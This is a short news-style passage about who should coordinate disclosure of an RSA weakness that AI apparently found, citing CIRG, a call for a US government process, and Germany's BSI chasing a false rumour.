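Nobody has the authority to order all of this. As Wayner pointed out in 2021, no single company is responsible for RSA, and volunteers maintain many of the programs that use it. CIRG offers advice on disclosing a break, but at launch it didn't explain on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal powers. MeriTalk reports that Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure called for a formal process across the US government to evaluate and disclose weaknesses that AI finds.

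A national process would not settle which other governments to tell. Anthropic shared its drafts with the US government before publication, but Germany's BSI spent that weekend examining a false rumour about RSA, which suggests nobody had told it what the drafts contained.
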